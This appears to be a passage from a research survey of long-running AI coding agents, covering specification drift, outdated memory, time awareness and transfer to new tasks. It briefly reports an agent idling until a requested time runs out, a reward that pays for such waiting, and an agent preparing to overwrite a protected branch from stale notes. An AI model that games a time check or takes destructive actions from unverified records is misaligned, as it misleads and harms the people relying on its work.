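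Compaction may have removed the rule, since a rule looks dispensable while nobody is using it. Long jobs go through compaction repeatedly, and each summary builds on the last. If each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them.

External memory protects against that loss but creates another risk. Suppose that the agent wrote "email reminders to late payers" in its notes on Tuesday morning. The committee objected that evening, and the agent changed the program but not the note. A new session that opens the notes on Wednesday finds a clear instruction in the agent's own records, with nothing to show that it no longer applies. A search for "reminders" would return it as highly relevant. (Some notes go out of date merely because time passes, without anyone changing a requirement.)

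An agent can also get the specification wrong without forgetting any of it. It may settle an ambiguity too early and build on its guess, so that the code already follows the wrong reading when the clarification arrives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which splitting instructions across several messages lowered models' performance by an average of 39%, and attributes the drop to this kind of early commitment. The experiment did not involve agents with tools, compilers or files, so the figure can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in coding.

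The outcomes in *When the Specification Emerges* don't show which of these occurred. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tests note-keeping separately. It uses 78 questions about long conversations in which a fact changes, such as where a friend lives. In one condition, the model has the relevant conversations in its prompt when it answers. In the other, it reads them one session at a time and rewrites a set of notes after each. It never sees a session again, so it has to answer from the notes, which can hold 300 characters, or about two text messages.

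GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the conversations in the prompt and 77% from its notes. It got 13 questions right only with the conversations and one only with the notes. Accuracy fell from 91% to 64% for GPT-4.1 and from 82% to 63% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Better models answered more questions correctly from the conversations, but their accuracy from notes improved less steadily.

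Because 300 characters might be too few, Patel also tested a larger limit on 25 of the questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. With 300 characters of notes, the model got 68% right when it had about two sessions to read and 28% when it had about 48. Raising the limit in proportion to the number of sessions, to about 7,150 characters, left the result at 28%. The extra space changed all 25 answers, but four went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

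The sample is too small to support Patel's conclusion that a larger memory does not fix the problem. Four gains and four losses in 25 questions are compatible with a true effect of about 20 points in either direction. The added sessions were also irrelevant to the questions, so they tested whether the model could find a relevant fact among a lot of irrelevant material, rather than whether it could keep up with many changes.

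*Supersede* is also weaker evidence about outdated notes than its title suggests. In both failures that Patel describes in detail, the notes had lost the fact altogether. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Patel did not run the same test on facts that never changed, so the results don't show how much of the 15-point drop comes from updating and how much from ordinary loss in summarising. Leading models made no mistakes when the whole history was in the prompt and each change was explicit.

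*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that outdated notes do damage. It sampled 100 sessions between coding agents and real users and looked for cases in which an agent acted on earlier information after evidence had appeared that it no longer held. A model proposed 60 such cases, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The consequences included failed tasks, corrections by the user and unsafe changes. In the paper's example, an agent has noted that a branch of a project is unprotected. The project's owners have since protected it, but the agent still prepares to overwrite the branch's history.

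Their remedy works just before the agent acts. The software has the model plan again with one stored record removed or altered. If the plan changes, the proposed action depended on that record, and the software checks whether the record is still true. It looks up facts that a machine can observe, such as whether a branch is protected, and asks the developer about intentions. It then corrects the stored record so the error doesn't recur in the next task. On 150 test cases with faulty records, the share of correct outcomes rose from 38.7% to 93.3%. The researchers planted the faults in the agent's memory, so the test doesn't show how often records go wrong in ordinary use. But it does show that agents can act correctly once a person or a program has established which records are still true.

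### Keeping the current specification outside the conversation

Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the losses they had measured with ProjectGuard, which keeps two descriptions of the project outside the agent's context. One stores each of the user's settled decisions in its own file, so that a later decision can revise an earlier one in place. The other lists the project's files, functions and classes, taken directly from the code. Before each request, a helper model uses both descriptions and the earlier requests to write a short brief for the agent. If it predicts that the remaining context will be too small for the work, it starts a new session with the project's description already loaded.

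With ProjectGuard, Claude Code's mean component score rose from 2.72 to 3.00, closing 90% of the gap to its score with the whole paper. The number of components with full marks rose from 118 to 181, and the number absent or wrong fell from 72 to 49. However, the component score improved on only 13 of the 20 papers. Codex, which had shown no loss on this measure, gained almost nothing, although its reuse of earlier modules improved on 15 of the 19 comparable papers. Yan and colleagues think this contrast suggests that ProjectGuard makes up for what Claude Code loses in compaction. This is plausible, but they didn't test the parts of ProjectGuard separately, and the helper's brief might improve the work for other reasons.

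Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, have the agent do more of the bookkeeping. It keeps four records:

- the problem it is working on and its current hypothesis
- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions, with the reasons for any change of direction
- links between parts of the project, such as a function and the documentation that describes it
- approaches that have repeatedly failed

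The harness prompts the agent to update these and assembles a short working brief from them by fixed rules, without using a model to summarise the history. When the agent's current focus changes, the new focus replaces the old one in the brief, but the old one stays in the log. Before certain edits, the harness also searches for other code that the change might affect. If the agent seems stuck, for instance because it keeps reading the same file, a separate session searches the full log for evidence the agent has overlooked.

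Zou and colleagues compared this with plain Claude Code on three sets of tasks, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. On chains of code reorganisations, the share completed in full rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. Those percentages fit 5 and 6 chains out of 17, so the improvement may be a single chain. A more convincing result on the same tasks is that the agent updated related imports, calls and documentation correctly in 95.4% of checks, up from 87.0%. On five long software tasks, the average reward rose from 0.427 to 0.576. On 37 chains from ChainSWE, the agent fixed 39.5% of the bugs instead of 35.1%, but it also broke 23 things that had worked before, compared with 16. The work took 38% longer on the reorganisations and 28% longer on ChainSWE.

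These gains are modest, and they don't all come from memory. In one ChainSWE example, both versions of the agent made the same overly broad change to fix a parsing bug. Plain Claude Code ran the tests for the bug, saw them pass and stopped, leaving ten regressions. With StateHarness, the agent had a record that related tests had passed earlier and an instruction to rerun the tests for any file it modified. It ran them, found a failure and narrowed the change. The instruction might have been enough without the record.

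StateHarness also hasn't been tested with a user who changes their mind about the specification. The ChainSWE agents received all the bug reports in a single request, and none of the results concerns a requirement that the user cancelled. ProjectGuard's test comes closer, because the invented histories can replace one module with another.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a simpler tool. They studied how agents lose track of which observations about a project are still accurate. Their software, Ledger, lists what the agent has observed, changed and attempted, without using a model to interpret the record. They found that agents need an explicit account of their own work more than they need a shorter history.

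### Size, revision and the harness

The evidence suggests that agents struggle more with revision, or deciding which statements still apply, than with the size of memory. A specification is usually small. Sixty requests of a hundred words each come to roughly 8,000 tokens, or 4% of a 200,000-token context window. The window fills up with the record of the agent's own work. A harness could keep every word the user has written and compact only the rest. The agent would then never lose the rule about juniors in compaction, but it would still have to work out that the user no longer wants the emails and now wants the printed list.

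*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how little an agent needs in its context when something else tracks the current situation. The agent plays *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which a typical run took over an hour and needed 67 strategic decisions from the model, plus about 500 minor ones. For each strategic decision, the harness builds a new prompt from five layers: standing instructions, a description of the type of decision and the legal moves, relevant rules of the game, summaries of past runs, and short strategy guides for particular situations. It never includes the transcript of earlier decisions. The message for each strategic decision stays at about 5,000 tokens however long the run lasts.

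On the easiest level, where human players win 16% of their runs, the agent won 3 of 10 games without summaries or guides and 6 of 10 with the guides. Ten games per condition are too few to establish a difference (*p* ≈ 0.37). Adding the summaries of past runs did not change the number of wins. Two publicly available agents that keep the whole transcript each lost all five of their games with the same main model, and one of them reached prompts of about 500,000 tokens. But these agents also differed in their interfaces and settings, and one often entered its moves incorrectly. Nobody has yet run the same agent with a growing transcript for comparison.

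The game suits a small memory because its rules don't change during a run and the software can read the cards, the enemies and the player's health at every decision. Forgetting an earlier turn does little harm when the current state of the game already reflects it. In the treasurer's project, the files show what the program does, but only the conversation records whether it is supposed to send emails, unless someone keeps a current version of the specification elsewhere.

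Agents seem to cope better when the user keeps the current requirements in a document. The four EvoCode-Bench tasks that work this way had an average multi-round score of 50.1, compared with about 21 for the two other kinds of task. Four tasks are too few to rule out that these were simply easier. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence, because the user has already revised the requirements and the agent only has to read the latest version.

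A harness can therefore remove much of the difficulty, but not all of it. No fixed rule can tell that "the committee isn't happy about the emails" cancels a requirement, so the model has to recognise this and change the right record. Training may help. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a shift from hand-written rules for managing memory towards training models to do it. Patel trained a small open model to keep its notes up to date, and its score on the real conversations rose from 7 correct answers out of 78 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%), though this was a single training run. Patel also cites OpenAI's own test of whether ChatGPT's memory updates outdated information, on which the success rate rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026.

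An agent can also keep good records and fail to act on them. In one of the long tasks used by Zou and colleagues, the agent had to reproduce a paper's data compression results. It measured 56.67 and 56.63 against targets of 57.50 and 56.75, recorded the mismatch, noted that the program might need further adjustment, and stopped.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people working with agents now rewrite a specification that has emerged through discussion as one coherent document, then restart the agent from it. The document should contain the settled requirements and list any open questions. Restarting removes wrong assumptions along with the old conversation, but the agent may have to repeat some exploration. The rewrite can also commit the agent to a provisional design too early, so where two designs remain plausible, the document should keep both, with the evidence for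 each.

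## Agents that do not notice time passing: the TicToc experiment

On Wednesday the treasurer's agent had to choose between answering from Monday's list and rereading the bank file. Cheng and colleagues built TicToc, a test of temporal blindness, around this kind of choice and first posted it in October 2025.

### The conversations and the votes

TicToc has 76 scenarios, each with its own tools. The facts hardly change in 29 of them, change occasionally in 25, and can change within seconds or minutes in 22. GPT-4o wrote conversations for each scenario based on hand-written examples. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed the faulty conversations, leaving 1,864.

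Every conversation ends with a message that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result if that result still holds. The user may ask again for something the agent has already looked up, ask whether a booking is in place, or repeat a request that failed earlier but might now succeed.

Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last message. The length of this gap depends on how fast the facts change. The table gives the averages.

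| Facts change | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| slowly | airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| now and then | hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| fast | stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the resulting 5,592 samples. Their options were to answer directly (0 points), lean towards answering directly (1), lean towards calling a tool (2), or call a tool (3). Cheng and colleagues kept a sample only if its average score was below 0.5 or above 2.5. That left 3,016 samples. People wanted a tool call in 1,112 of them and a direct answer in 1,904. (The paper's text swaps the two thresholds, but on its own scale a score near 3 means "call a tool".) Voters hesitated or disagreed on the other 46%, so the test covers only cases in which people clearly preferred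 one option.

The two groups differ in size, and an agent that always made the choice favoured in the larger one would be right 63% of the time. Cheng and colleagues therefore work out the accuracy in each group separately and take the mean, which they call the normalised alignment rate:

NAR = ½ × (share of "tool" samples where the agent calls a tool + share of "direct" samples where it doesn't)

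Suppose an agent calls a tool on 80% of the samples that need one and on 60% of those that don't. Its accuracies are 80% and 40%, so its rate, the average of the two, is 60%. Random guessing and always calling a tool both give 50%.

### What 18 models did with a timestamp

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation look identical to a model, so it can score above 50% only by judging from the subject. Stock market orders, for example, go out of date faster than baggage rules. The best of the 18 models scored just above 55%.

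The more informative test put the date and time at the start of every message. Some models improved, mainly OpenAI's and the larger Qwen3 models, but all of them stayed under 65%. Most called tools more often in both groups, including the one in which people wanted a direct answer. The timestamps made them more likely to check things in general, but not much better at telling when a check was needed. Stating the gap directly ("2 minutes passed") added at most four points and usually nothing, so difficulty subtracting times can't explain the low scores.

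The models did call tools more often after many turns than after few, even among samples with similar gaps. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, a 2025 study, offers a possible reason. It found that models could use the amount of text in a conversation as a rough measure of how long it had lasted. That measure misses time when nobody is writing, such as the two days between the treasurer's messages.

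Cheng and colleagues compared results with and without written reasoning only in the Qwen3 models, where it helped little or not at all. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces referred to a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time. Some of the smaller models also failed to follow their own reasoning. In a quarter of its runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model concluded that it should answer directly and then called a tool. Models with 8 billion parameters or more did this in about 2% of runs.

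The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The voters saw all three versions of a conversation side by side, which draws attention to the time gap, and they knew they were judging whether to call a tool. Each model was given one version and simply had to respond.

The normalised alignment rate measures agreement with people, which is also different from doing the job well. It treats a needless check and a missed check as equally bad. For the treasurer, rereading the bank file takes about a second, but an old list on the notice board publicly shows members as unpaid when they have paid. An agent that always checks would be close to ideal for that job, but it would score 50% on TicToc.

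### Prompts and preference training

Cheng and colleagues first tried reminding the agent that the environment may change and that it should be aware of elapsed time, but this had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool substantially raised the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most other models.

Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of responses and adjusts its weights so that the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. They also demanded a wider margin between the two where the voters had been more certain. If *S* is the average vote, the margin is

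δ = |*S* − 1.5|

which is 1.5 for a unanimous vote and zero for a tie. After one pass through the training data, all five models they trained, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, made large gains on 26 scenarios that had played no part in the training.

The results on new scenarios show that the models learned more than a list of subjects. But the time gaps in training and testing came from the same few ranges. No TicToc conversation has a two-week gap, for example, so it is unknown how the trained models would handle one.

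A later paper, *TIME* (Das, 2026), extends the result to larger models. Das trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on timestamped dialogues, in which some turns held only a timestamp to represent silence. At every size, the trained models beat the originals on 77 test scenarios involving matters such as long absences, approaching deadlines and impossible dates. Das also designed the test, but four of its seven categories had no counterpart in the training data.

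### Newer models notice the date and may still ignore it

The models that Cheng and colleagues name date from 2025 or earlier. A more recent study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), tested five models on Chinese-language conversations that a user resumes after a long break. In one, the user books a medical check-up for May 6, and the notes say to fast beforehand and rest early. On June 5 the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can look up the date with a clock tool, but nothing in the record shows whether the check-up took place.

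When the prompt left out the date, the four models that display their reasoning called the clock in 94% of cases. In 92 answers, the agent had called the clock and the appointment had already passed, yet in 42 of them it still treated the appointment as upcoming. For example, it might tell the user to prepare for an examination that was a month in the past.

This failure differs from the one in the Qwen3 traces, which contained few mentions of time. Su and colleagues pooled 346 responses from three conditions in which the agent had the current date. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the appointment had passed in 342 of them, but in 116 its final answer still treated the appointment as upcoming. The mistake was no rarer after a longer break, and when the harness supplied the clock reading, the error rate rose from 18 in 93 after 30 days to 30 in 93 after 120 days.

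The models differed widely in how often they made the mistake. After calling the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24 answers, Qwen3.5 in 19 of 23, hy3 in 3 of 24, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the appointment date and was wrong in 25 of 26 answers.

The harness could remove the error. Putting the current date in the prompt reduced it from 71 to 28 cases in 118 matched pairs. Adding a note with both dates and whether the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 cases in 123 pairs. The note gave the agent the only fact it needed. Stating the elapsed time hardly helped in TicToc, but an agent told that "three hours have passed" still has to judge how quickly hotel rooms sell out.

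Even with the note, about half of the answers contained wording that suggested the appointment had taken place, although the user might have missed or moved it. This count is based on keywords and includes cautious phrasings, so the share of answers that actually assumed the appointment had happened is probably lower.

Agents also have trouble with timing when they must act while their surroundings change. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks in a simulated home that require correct timing. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of them, and Codex met them on 8 with either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the agents was close to reliable, and a difference of two tasks is too small to show which is better.

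### Judging how long one's own work takes

An agent can have access to today's date and still be unable to tell how long its own work takes. This matters when a person sets a deadline or when the agent decides what it can finish before the person returns.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them doing the tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant relation to the real times. Garikaparthi suggests that the larger models draw on what they have learned about how long people take.

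Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 chose correctly on 2 of 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. This result is less bad than it sounds, because Garikaparthi picked these pairs for being exceptions to the usual rule that harder tasks take longer. The times in the published example are also close, at 9.4 seconds for the "hard" task and 10.1 seconds for the "medium" one. On randomly chosen pairs, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect.

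The best evidence on long work comes from *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested three recent agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to programming and automated research. In one experiment, each agent predicted how long a task would take it, and a fresh session then did the task without a time limit. In another, the prompt asked the agent to work for a set period, between one minute and 60 hours.

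| | Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Typical error of a forecast | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

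Most forecasts were too long, but they rose roughly in proportion to the real times. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, however, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every task when asked to rebuild programs from their compiled versions. Opus seemed well calibrated only because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes. The tasks in the two experiments differ too much to measure progress between them.

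Keeping to a requested time is a separate skill from forecasting. Astra was the best of the three at it, although its forecasts were no better than Fable's. Fable mostly ran for as long as the task seemed to need, whatever the request. To find out whether the harness was responsible, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Fable still ended only 1 of 98 runs on time. Astra ended 27% of its runs on time, down from 61%, but its running time still followed the request far more closely than Fable's did in either harness.

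Even when Astra ended a task on time, it had not always worked until then. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 practical tasks that it had ended on time. In 11, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. More time seldom helped, since the longest requested time produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

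Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished job had taken, as long as the transcript contained clues such as timestamps in logs or the durations of tool calls. When Sol could consult the finished session, its estimates were typically off by only 7%. After the researchers removed the clues, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and those of Fable and Astra by about 2.6. The models had evidently used the clues to work out the time. Garikaparthi's models had no such clues, which may be why GPT-4o's estimates after the fact were about five times too long.

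### Whether the architecture is to blame

Garikaparthi calls the limitation architectural and argues that external timestamps will not be enough. This is partly correct, because a transformer receives tokens in an order that doesn't show how much time passed between them. The same 200 tokens may take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the model has no information about which machine it is running on.

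Such a model may still be able to take account of time once it has the information. The clearest evidence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Das, who changed the weights of open models, kept the transformer design, and got much better behaviour. Differences between commercial models also support this. Sol and Astra ran in the same harness with access to the same clocks, yet Astra followed the requested times far more closely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually gave advice for an appointment that had already passed, while V4.1-Flash never did. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the makers may have changed more than the training, but they show that the failure isn't common to all current models.

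In a negotiation experiment, a model failed to use information it already had. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model bargain over a job offer with a time limit of four to six minutes. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute. The prompt explained this rule, so the copies could have worked out how much time remained.

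GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it was told only the total time at the start. Showing the seconds left at every turn raised this to 32%. When the limit was a number of turns instead, the model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so it could bargain under a limit. In a later batch, Sehgal and colleagues told the model to estimate the elapsed time before each move, without giving it a clock. The deal rate rose from about 2% to 36%, more than with the countdown. The same instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did, and it didn't help GPT-5-mini.

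A reminder to act with urgency, without a number, also worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. This suggests that part of the model's difficulty was turning a number into a decision to settle. Sehgal and colleagues leave the cause open. It might be the architecture's lack of a time signal, a lack of training on time, or a tendency to give less weight to a deadline mentioned early in the conversation.

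Training for punctuality has a trap of its own. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes a reward for models that work against a time limit *T*. A late answer earns nothing. A successful one earns its ordinary reward plus a bonus proportional to

*U*(*t*) = sin(π/2 × *t*/*T*)

where *t* is the time used. The bonus grows until the deadline, to encourage the model to use all the time it has. But the formula pays just as much to a model that finishes early and waits, which is how Astra ended some of its runs.

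One limit does come from how these models run, because a model producing text gets no new clock reading until it calls a tool or the harness intervenes. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving elapsed time to a model with frozen weights as a hidden numerical signal instead of as text. A harness could also split long stretches of thinking into shorter ones and report the time between them.

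For work that lasts days, the longer gaps matter more, because circumstances can change while an agent waits for a person's reply. The harness can measure those gaps exactly because they fall between calls to the model. In the rowing club's case, it could compare the dates of the bank file and the last list and tell the agent that the list is out of date. It could not do this for every fact in the record, because somebody has to decide which facts can expire and how soon. TicToc tests that judgement, but the newer studies don't repeat its test on current models.

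## Unfamiliar tasks and rules that must be discovered

The argument's remaining obstacle is weak transfer to new tasks, and a task can be new in several ways. If the rowing club merges with eleven others, the agent has to process twelve bank files instead of one. The job is longer, but every step is familiar. If the club moves its accounts to a program the agent has never used, the agent has to learn a new environment, though it can try commands and see what they do. Or the column the agent took for the payment date may actually hold the date the bank processed the payment. The agent then has to notice that its assumption is false, find the real rule and redo everything that relied on the old one.

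An agent may cope with longer tasks but fail under unfamiliar rules. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark based on rows of cells that change by simple rules, varies task length and rules separately. Agents trained on 32-step tasks had success rates that were, in relative terms, 4% to 6% lower on 64-step tasks and 30% to 42% lower under rules absent from their training. These were conventional reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, and none succeeded more than 9% of the time, so only the contrast between the two declines is of interest here.

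### The same task, only longer

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, isolates the effect of task length on training. The researchers built tasks that required the same decision rules and reasoning but different numbers of actions. Training became severely unstable on the longer tasks, even though no single decision was harder.

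The study attributes this to exploration and to credit assignment (working out which steps earned the reward). Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and training rewards it only for finishing the whole task. In a batch of 64 attempts, about 26 earn the reward if the task has four steps, and about two if it has 16. With 32 steps, usually none do, so the model has nothing to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model of such tasks, that training on full-length tasks from the start needs exponentially more attempts than a curriculum that starts with short tasks and lengthens them.

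The ICML study shortened the tasks by giving agents higher-level actions that each bundle several steps and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shortened tasks could often handle longer versions without further training, which the study calls horizon generalisation.

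In another experiment, much less carried over. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on four-step workflows until it made no mistakes on them. It then completed 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the 16-step ones. Its error rate per step must have risen in the longer workflows, because it had stopped making errors in the four-step ones. Even with a correct record of the earlier steps, it chose the right action on steps after the fourth only 68.8% of the time in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% of the time in the 16-step ones. At 68.8% per step, the probability of getting the last four steps of an eight-step workflow right is 22%, close to the observed 25%.

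Models could learn the longer workflows when trained on them directly. The training examples gave the correct action at every step, which avoids the problem of sparse rewards. The longer workflows also required the model to track more intermediate results, so they differed from the shorter ones in more than the number of steps.

Earlier theory helps explain why results vary so much. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates how far beyond its training distance an agent can get if its skill carries over to only some more distant goals. The agent's reach is 1.125 times what it would be with no carry-over if the skill carries over for one goal in ten, and unlimited if it carries over for one in two. A moderate improvement in training could therefore greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can manage.

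Long training tasks don't always cause instability either. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed horizon of 50 helped models learn AppWorld, whose harder tasks involve several apps, but destabilised training on BFCL, a test of tool use. Length seems to make training expensive and difficult but not impossible, which is consistent with the rapid rise in measured time horizons.

### Games without instructions

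The best-known test of agents in new environments is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions or a stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. It must find out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

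The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person typically completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, then its score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that completed only the first level, with twice the human number of actions, would score about 1.7% for the game.

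The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and the table shows how quickly this changed. The July result comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; the September results from ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; and the December results from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that retains the model's reasoning |
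| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The human reference is 100%, although a given person may well fail some of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The human figure for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

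Much of the apparent weakness in transfer was a memory problem. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from the context. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. With these two settings changed, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

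A harness can also contribute too much to a score. Zeng and colleagues wrote one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has observed, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. But those games are easier than the private ones, and harness designers can study them first. The ARC Prize Foundation found that a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to GPT-6 Astra's result, which came from unpublished games and a harness that only preserved reasoning and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize observed that Astra worked out each game's rules for itself and invented a shorthand to track them.

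The games' visual form was another source of difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, as closely as possible. In this form, people needed a median of 23 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 24, although it had scored 0.4% on the original test. The text versions were not exact equivalents because some puzzles depend on spatial layout.

Companies may have trained their newer models on many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. During one of them, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt did not explain the code. Such training would make ARC-AGI-3 a test of new games in a familiar genre. Good results would still show a form of transfer, but they would be weaker evidence that a model can handle an environment nobody anticipated.

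### Hidden rules over hundreds of steps

ARC-AGI-3 also requires agents to revise some of their earlier beliefs, because later levels keep a game's basic mechanics but add new objects and constraints (*VISTA*, 2026). *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; also at ICML 2026) makes discovering the rules the whole task. The agent investigates one of three environments and then submits a description of how it works, which a language model grades.

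In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a grid marked with the letters A to E, each of which affects its score or energy under certain conditions. For example, landing on A earns two points if the total number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise loses one. In Sequence Exploration, the agent enters pairs of five-letter sequences and tries to infer the five transformations that the software applies to them. In the Alien Genetics Laboratory, it breeds organisms that carry three copies of each gene instead of two, so an agent that relies on ordinary biology will make mistakes.

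The agents could run Python programs and keep notes. Standard runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls. The often-quoted figures of more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls for the heaviest setting are for one model, GLM-4.5, in the genetics laboratory.

Luo and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a large Qwen3 model. Human participants did much better than any of them. Gemini did best in Mystery Grid and the genetics laboratory. All five did poorly on the letter sequences, where GLM-4.5 never averaged more than about 4 points out of 100, however many steps it had.

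To test whether length or difficulty caused the poor performance, Luo and colleagues varied the number of hidden rules in Mystery Grid and let GLM-4.5 explore without a limit. They gave 20 points for each correct rule and divided the total by the maximum possible.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score (% of maximum) | 34.4 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Average points, before division | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
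| Tool calls | 46 | 70 | 84 | 87 | 88 |

They conclude that length is probably the main bottleneck. The middle row, calculated from the published percentages, makes this doubtful. The agent earned 5.6 points with either two rules or five, or about one correct rule in every three or four runs. The percentage falls only because the maximum rises. Perhaps the agent stopped exploring too soon, since its tool calls hardly increased after the third rule. Or perhaps it could work out only the easiest rule, and the obstacle was the difficulty of the others. Even with a single rule to find, it failed about two-thirds of the time.

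More exploration didn't reliably help. In Mystery Grid, GLM-4.5's average peaked at 7.3 points with 125 steps and was 6.6 with 150, a difference of about one correct rule over 32 runs. When agents could decide when to stop, Gemini gained around 4 points in the genetics laboratory with less than half as many tool calls. DeepSeek-V3 cut its calls there from 71 to 12 and also scored slightly higher. These agents had evidently learned very little from the additional experiments in the fixed-length runs.

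Luo and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is a lack of basic abilities, such as logical reasoning, planning and memory management. The other is in-context locking, their term for a tendency to stick to an early assumption or habit. As evidence of locking, they show that GLM-4.5's word choices became more predictable as a run went on. That fits locking, but it would also happen if the agent had good reason to become more confident, or if its reports became repetitive. Their reading of individual transcripts is more direct evidence.

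Limited memory may also have contributed. The harness kept at most 200 messages and discarded the oldest, so in the longest runs an agent lost the record of its early experiments unless it had written them down. Luo and colleagues got better results from long runs by clearing the conversation when it neared the context limit and telling the agent to reread its notes.

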